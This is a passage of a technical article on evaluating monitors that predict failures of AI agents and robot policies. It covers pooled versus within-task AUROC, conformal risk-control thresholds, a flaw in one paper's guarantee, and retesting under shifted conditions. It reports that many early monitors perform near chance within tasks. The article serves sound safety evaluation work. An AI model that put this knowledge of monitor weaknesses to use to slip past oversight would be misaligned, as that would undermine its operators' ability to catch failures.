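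| | Failed | Flagged | Failure rate if flagged | Failure rate if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 0.3 | 10 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 10% (1 of 10) | 10% (9 of 90) |
| T = 1 | 40 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 40% (32 of 80) | 40% (8 of 20) |
| Pooled | 50 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 37% (33 of 90) | 15% (17 of 110) |

At either temperature alone, flagged runs fail no more often than the others. In the pooled data they fail more than twice as often, because the higher temperature causes both more flags and more failures. A standard significance test on the pooled data would give a p-value below 0.001, and collecting more runs would only make the false result look more certain.

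Pooling runs across temperatures can also hide a useful flag. Suppose instead that 40 runs fail at T = 0.3, and the program flags 10 runs, 8 of which fail. At T = 1, only 10 runs fail, and the program flags 80 runs, including all 10 failures. Flagged runs fail more often than unflagged runs at both temperatures (80% against 36% at T = 0.3, and 12.5% against 0% at T = 1), but less often in the pooled data (20% against 29%).

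The remedy is to calculate the correlation or AUROC separately within each setting. To get a single figure, an engineer can then average the AUROCs, weighting each by its number of failure-success pairs. In the table's example, the pooled AUROC is 0.64, but the AUROC within each temperature is 0.5, so the average is also 0.5.

The table also shows that with a fixed threshold, the share of flagged runs jumps from 10% to 80% when the temperature changes. Operators can track this share on a live system without labelled outcomes, and a sudden jump is a reason to check the settings.

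### Add noise of a known size

A negative control is a test in which the engineer knows in advance that there is nothing to find. Here, the engineer takes a few hundred recorded inputs, adds random noise of several known sizes to their outputs, and recalculates the score each time. The noise is unrelated to the inputs, so it can't show which inputs are difficult.

Any measure of disagreement will rise with the noise, so a rise alone doesn't disqualify it. The test is whether the score still differs between inputs when the noise is zero and keeps them in the same order as the noise grows. The disagreement score in BOKBO, which followed σ almost perfectly, would fail because all eight candidates are identical without noise, so every scene scores zero.

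A score based on the policy's samples can pass when the added noise is low but fail when it is high, because the added variance is then much larger than the policy's own variance. For text, randomly replacing a fixed share of the words in each sample gives a similar control.

A second control shuffles the outcomes among the runs of each task and recalculates the AUROC, perhaps 1,000 times. The spread of the results shows how large an AUROC can arise by chance. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used this method and also checked that their procedure could detect a signal. The AUROC was 1.000 for a feature that encoded the outcome, and it stayed near 0.5 for random noise or with shuffled labels.

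### Compare with trivial predictors

A signal is useful only if it adds to what the engineer already knows. The simplest test is to compare it with the sampling temperature alone. In the table above, a rule that flags every run at T = 1 and none at T = 0.3 has a pooled AUROC of 0.70, which is higher than the disagreement flag's.

Output length is another good comparison for text, because sequence probability gives long answers a higher warning score and some automatic graders also mark long answers down. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compared eight uncertainty scores under seven ways of grading answers, on four collections of questions and four models. Length alone was competitive with the uncertainty scores when graders compared the words or the numerical representation of an answer with a reference answer,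 but it came last when language models did the grading.

A grader's mistakes can make a score look informative when it isn't. Suppose half of the answers are long, and 70% of both long and short answers are correct. The grader wrongly rejects 30% of the correct long answers but makes no other mistakes. A score that marks long answers as suspect then has an AUROC of 0.61, even though length is unrelated to correctness. Grading errors unrelated to the score do less damage, because they only pull its AUROC towards 0.5.

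Santilli and colleagues had people label 450 answers and found that language-model graders matched those labels most closely. They recommend checking these graders against human labels before using them on a new task. They also warn against using the same model to grade answers and to compute the uncertainty score, because the two could then make the same errors.

### Separate hard tasks from failing runs

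Task identity is often the strongest of the trivial predictors. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues report a real case that matches the earlier example of tasks A and B. An agent attempted two programming tasks from Django, a framework for building websites, ten times each. It solved one task nine times and the other once. Scoring every run by its task's failure rate again gives a pooled AUROC of 0.900 and a within-task AUROC of 0.500.

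The relation between these figures is

pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × cross-task AUROC

where w is the share of failure–success pairs in which both runs come from the same task and the same model. If task u has P_u failed runs and N_u successful ones,

w = Σ_u P_u N_u / (Σ_u P_u × Σ_u N_u)

The two Django tasks together have ten failures and ten successes, which makes 100 failure-success pairs. Nine of these pairs fall within each task, so w, the within-task share, is 0.18. The predictor ranks 81 of the 82 cross-task pairs correctly, an AUROC of 0.988. The formula gives an overall AUROC of 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.988 = 0.90.

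The share of comparisons made within the same task and model, w, shrinks quickly as tasks are added. In the study's data it was never above 0.07%, so nearly all the comparisons behind a pooled AUROC were between different tasks or different models. A signal could separate failed from successful runs perfectly within every task and still barely change the pooled AUROC.

The same formula works for temperatures instead of tasks. In the earlier table, 44% of the pairs come from the same temperature and have an AUROC of 0.5. The other 56% have an AUROC of 0.75, so the pooled AUROC is 0.64.

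Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed four collections of repeated agent runs, mostly on programming tasks. The largest had about 80,000 runs by three Llama models. The predictor in the first four rows of the table used features such as message length, repetition and error messages. The predictor in the last row used only the failure rate on each task.

| What the predictor saw | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
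|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| First 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| First 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| First 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Nothing from the current run | 0.95 | 0.50 |

The later rows exclude short runs, which alone could have changed the results. But among runs of at least ten turns, the within-task figure still rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten.

Other methods did no better early on. Automata reached 0.507 after one turn. EarlyEval, another published monitor, scored between 0.49 and 0.52 after one step on 67,000 runs by a Qwen model. Predictors trained on a model's internal activations averaged 0.51. A simple predictor based on length had a higher pooled AUROC than the best of them, but only 0.50 within tasks. Overall, the early monitors had within-task AUROCs of about 0.50 to 0.55.

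Failures were easier to predict for weaker agents. Across 17 models in one collection, within-task AUROC fell as capability rose (correlation −0.66). It was 0.83 for the weakest model and below 0.5 for the two strongest. A test on an old or small model may overstate how well a monitor will work on a newer or larger one.

The study didn't directly test token confidence or sample disagreement, so its figures are more useful as a warning about evaluation than as evidence about those signals. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) comes closer to testing them. Bulut predicted whether two small models would solve mathematics problems, first using only the problem and the model's identity, then adding 15 measurements from the first 512 tokens, including entropy. The AUROC was 0.83 without the measurements and 0.85 with them. There were only 17 test problems, and the 95% interval for the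 gain ran from −0.05 to 0.17, so a useful gain remains possible.

In a separate analysis, Bulut rebuilt a published method that predicts success from a model's activations after four tokens. Its AUROC was 0.849 when pooled across problems but 0.496 within problems.

The task-identity baseline needs a different failure rate for the pooled AUROC than for the within-task AUROC. For the pooled figure, a task's failure rate should leave out the current run, so that the run's outcome isn't used to predict itself. Within a task, that method makes failed runs look safer than successful ones. In the Django task with one failure in ten, the failed run gets a rate of 0 out of 9 and each successful run gets 1 out of 9, so the within-task AUROC is 0. Averaging over all ten runs gives every run the same rate, and the within-task AUROC is 0.5, as it should be.

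### What a difficulty signal can still support

A signal that only identifies hard tasks can help decide which tasks to attempt, which model to use, how much computation to spend, and which tasks to give to a person from the start. It can't show whether to stop a run already under way.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared these uses by replaying recorded runs under a fixed token budget. With two million tokens for 500 tasks, an agent that took the tasks in turn solved 53. When tasks were chosen using another model's results on them, the agent solved 162, close to the 173 possible with exact knowledge of its own success rates. These policies also used each task's average token use, which an engineer wouldn't know for new tasks.

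On a different model's runs, stopping unpromising attempts after five turns solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than allocating tokens by difficulty. Doing both solved 0.6 to 4.2 fewer tasks than allocation alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

They then simulated monitors of different quality to find out when early stopping would help. It began to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of ten million tokens, and 0.93 with five million. If the monitor made more of its mistakes on hard tasks, the required AUROC rose to between 0.90 and 1.00. The requirement is probably this high because allocation by difficulty already favours tasks on which most runs succeed, which leaves few failures to stop.

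These thresholds apply when the goal is to save tokens. When a failure could injure someone, a needless stop may matter little in comparison, so a much weaker monitor could be worth having. The engineer would have to repeat the calculation, weighing possible injuries against needless stops.

### Set the threshold on fresh data

Setting the threshold between "execute" and "stop" requires labelled data that was not used to train a predictor, choose a signal or fit a temperature. Otherwise the threshold will fit chance patterns in the data already used.

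Conformal risk control is a method for setting a threshold. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) proved in *Conformal Risk Control* that it keeps the expected loss on the next case below a chosen limit. For a robot that executes an action whenever its warning score is at most the threshold τ, the loss is 1 if it executes an unsafe action and 0 otherwise.

1. Collect n labelled decisions and choose a limit ε, such as 5%.
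2. For each possible τ, count the decisions that the robot would execute and that are unsafe. Call this number k.
3. Take the largest τ for which (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε.

The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next decision is unsafe. With 375 decisions and a limit of 5%, k can be at most 17. With fewer than 19 decisions, even k = 0 doesn't meet the limit, so the robot can't execute anything.

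The proof has two main conditions. The old and new decisions must be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probabilities, and the loss on each decision must never fall as τ rises. Even then, the guarantee holds only on average over possible sets of calibration data, so an unlucky set can give a threshold that is too permissive.

Singh and colleagues used this method to decide when the robot should refuse all eight candidates. They repeatedly split their data into training, calibration and test sets, and counted the splits in which at most 5% of the executed test decisions were unsafe.

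| Score | How the candidates varied | Splits that met the 5% target | Median unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | Added noise | 12% | not given |
| Confidence | Added noise | 15% | not given |
| Confidence | Temperature sampling | 49% | 6.7% |
| Learned predictor | Added noise | 86% | 2.7% |
| Learned predictor | Added noise with σ = 0.25 | 34% | 8.7% |

In the last row, σ was above the range used for calibration, which ended at 0.20.

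The 86% comes from the smaller version of the experiment, with 50 cells; the figure was 94% with 250 cells. Chance may explain most of the missed targets in the smaller version. If its test sets had the same proportions as in the larger one, each contained 75 decisions, of which the robot executed about 58. Three unsafe decisions would be enough to miss the target, and with a true unsafe share of 2.7%, a test set would miss it about 21% of the time.

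The learned predictor's results may also be too favourable. The preprint describes assigning individual decisions to the three sets at random. If the five decisions in a cell come from the same scene, the predictor will often be tested on scenes it trained on. An engineer should keep all decisions from one scene or run in the same set.

A simpler method chose the threshold with the fewest violations on held-out data among those that executed at least 80% of decisions. Its median unsafe share was nearly as low, at 3.4% compared with 3.1% for conformal risk control in the larger experiment. But its results varied more, with a 95th percentile of 14.3% compared with 6.1%. The 80% requirement may account for part of that spread.

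### What the guarantee covers

Singh and colleagues state as a theorem that at most a share ε of executed decisions will be unsafe. Their method doesn't guarantee this. Its loss is 1 only when a decision is both executed and unsafe, so it limits the share of all decisions that are executed and unsafe. To get the unsafe share among executed decisions, one must divide by the share that the robot executes:

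P(unsafe given executed) = P(executed and unsafe) / P(executed)

With a limit of 5%, if the robot executes 78% of decisions, the method allows up to 0.05/0.78, or about 6.4%, of the executed decisions to be unsafe. If the robot executed only 5% of decisions, all of them could be unsafe and it would still meet the guaranteed limit.

An uninformative score gives a more realistic counterexample. If 8.6% of 375 calibration decisions are unsafe, there are about 32 violations. The method raises the threshold until 17 of them pass, and the robot executes a little over half of all decisions. About 4.7% of all decisions are then both executed and unsafe, which meets the guarantee. But the unsafe share among executed decisions is still 8.6%, because the score removed safe and unsafe actions at the same rate, as random selection would. This is probably why the two free signals missed the target so often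 under added noise.

The error in the proof is a single step. It applies the standard argument, which limits the probability of an executed violation, and then writes the result as a probability given execution. (The preprint also prints the rule with the smallest threshold that meets the condition instead of the largest, which would mean executing nothing.)

The standard proof doesn't directly apply to the unsafe share among executed decisions either. That share can rise or fall as the threshold rises, since letting through one more safe decision lowers it. Angelopoulos and colleagues showed that the method can fail by almost any amount when the loss can rise or fall in this way.

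A later result fills the gap at a price. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, analysed a rule that picks the most permissive threshold at which the error rate among accepted cases meets the target α. The true error rate among accepted cases is then at most

α + 2 max(α, 1 − α) E[K] / (n + 1)

K is the largest number of places the threshold moves in the ranking of cases when one case is left out. K is usually small if the score ranks cases well, and an engineer can estimate its average by resampling the data. With a target of 5% and an average K of 3, the limit is 6.5% for 375 cases and 5.2% for 3,750.

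*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) gives methods for both kinds of limit and explains when each is suitable. A limit on all decisions suits cases where total harm must stay within a fixed amount. If a robot makes 1,000 decisions a day, a 5% limit allows up to 50 unsafe executions on average, whether the robot executes 100 actions or 900. A limit on executed decisions suits cases where an operator has to trust each action the robot carries out.

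The limit also needs to be compared with the failure rate when the robot never refuses. Singh and colleagues report a test with a limit of ε = 10%, but only 8.6% of decisions were unsafe before any refusals, so executing every decision would have met the limit without any signal.

### Retest under changed conditions

The guarantee no longer holds when new decisions stop resembling the calibration data. In BOKBO, the median unsafe share passed the 5% target as soon as the noise level σ left the calibrated range, reaching 5.4% at σ = 0.21 and 6.3% at σ = 0.22. Users can detect such a rise only if someone is still labelling outcomes.

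New tasks had a similar effect. When Singh and colleagues trained the predictor on seven tasks and tested it on the other three, it met the 5% target on 74% of splits for tomato sauce, 71% for milk and 42% for ketchup. They count tomato sauce and milk as successes, but the median unsafe shares for those tasks were 5.2% and 5.7%, above the target. A predictor trained on OpenVLA-OFT and applied to π0-FAST met the target on only 42% of splits.

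Averages over tasks can also hide poor results on a single task. With one threshold for all ten tasks in the larger experiment, the robot met the target on 94% of splits overall but on only 71% for the ketchup task. Separate thresholds for each task raised the lowest figure for any task to 93%, but reduced the share of decisions executed from 80% to 74%. They also need more data, because with about 38 calibration decisions per task and a 5% limit, each threshold has to lie below the score of the first unsafe decision.

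An engineer should repeat the test after any change to the model, the sampling settings, the effort level, the tasks or the cameras, and should include conditions where failure is likely. No threshold on sample disagreement will catch errors that the model repeats in every sample, so the test should also include some tasks where the model is known to make such errors.

### How many runs are enough

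For within-task AUROC, the useful quantity is the number of tasks with both successes and failures. If a signal is pure chance, the standard deviation of its within-task AUROC is

√(Σ_u P_u N_u (P_u + N_u + 1) / 12) / Σ_u P_u N_u

With 50 tasks that each have five failures and five successes, the standard deviation of the AUROC is 0.027. A test at the usual 5% significance level has an 80% chance of detecting a signal if its true AUROC is about 2.8 standard deviations from 0.5, or around 0.58 in this case. If each of the 50 tasks has only one failure in ten runs, the standard deviation is 0.045 and the true AUROC has to be about 0.63.

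Testing for rare failures takes far more runs. Suppose an engineer watches n independent runs that the signal has accepted, and none fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is close to 3/n.

| Accepted runs without a failure | Upper 95% limit on the failure rate |
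|---|---|
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n. Only accepted runs count toward n, so if the signal accepts 78% of runs, you need about 385 runs to get 300 accepted ones.

The runs must also be independent. Ten runs on each of 30 tasks give much less information than 300 runs on different tasks, because runs of the same task tend to end the same way. A common approximation of the effective number of runs divides the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the share of the variance in outcomes that lies between tasks. In one of the agent collections, about 70% of the variance lay between combinations of task and model. With ρ = 0.7, the 300 runs count as about 41, and if none of them fail, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 7% instead of 1%.
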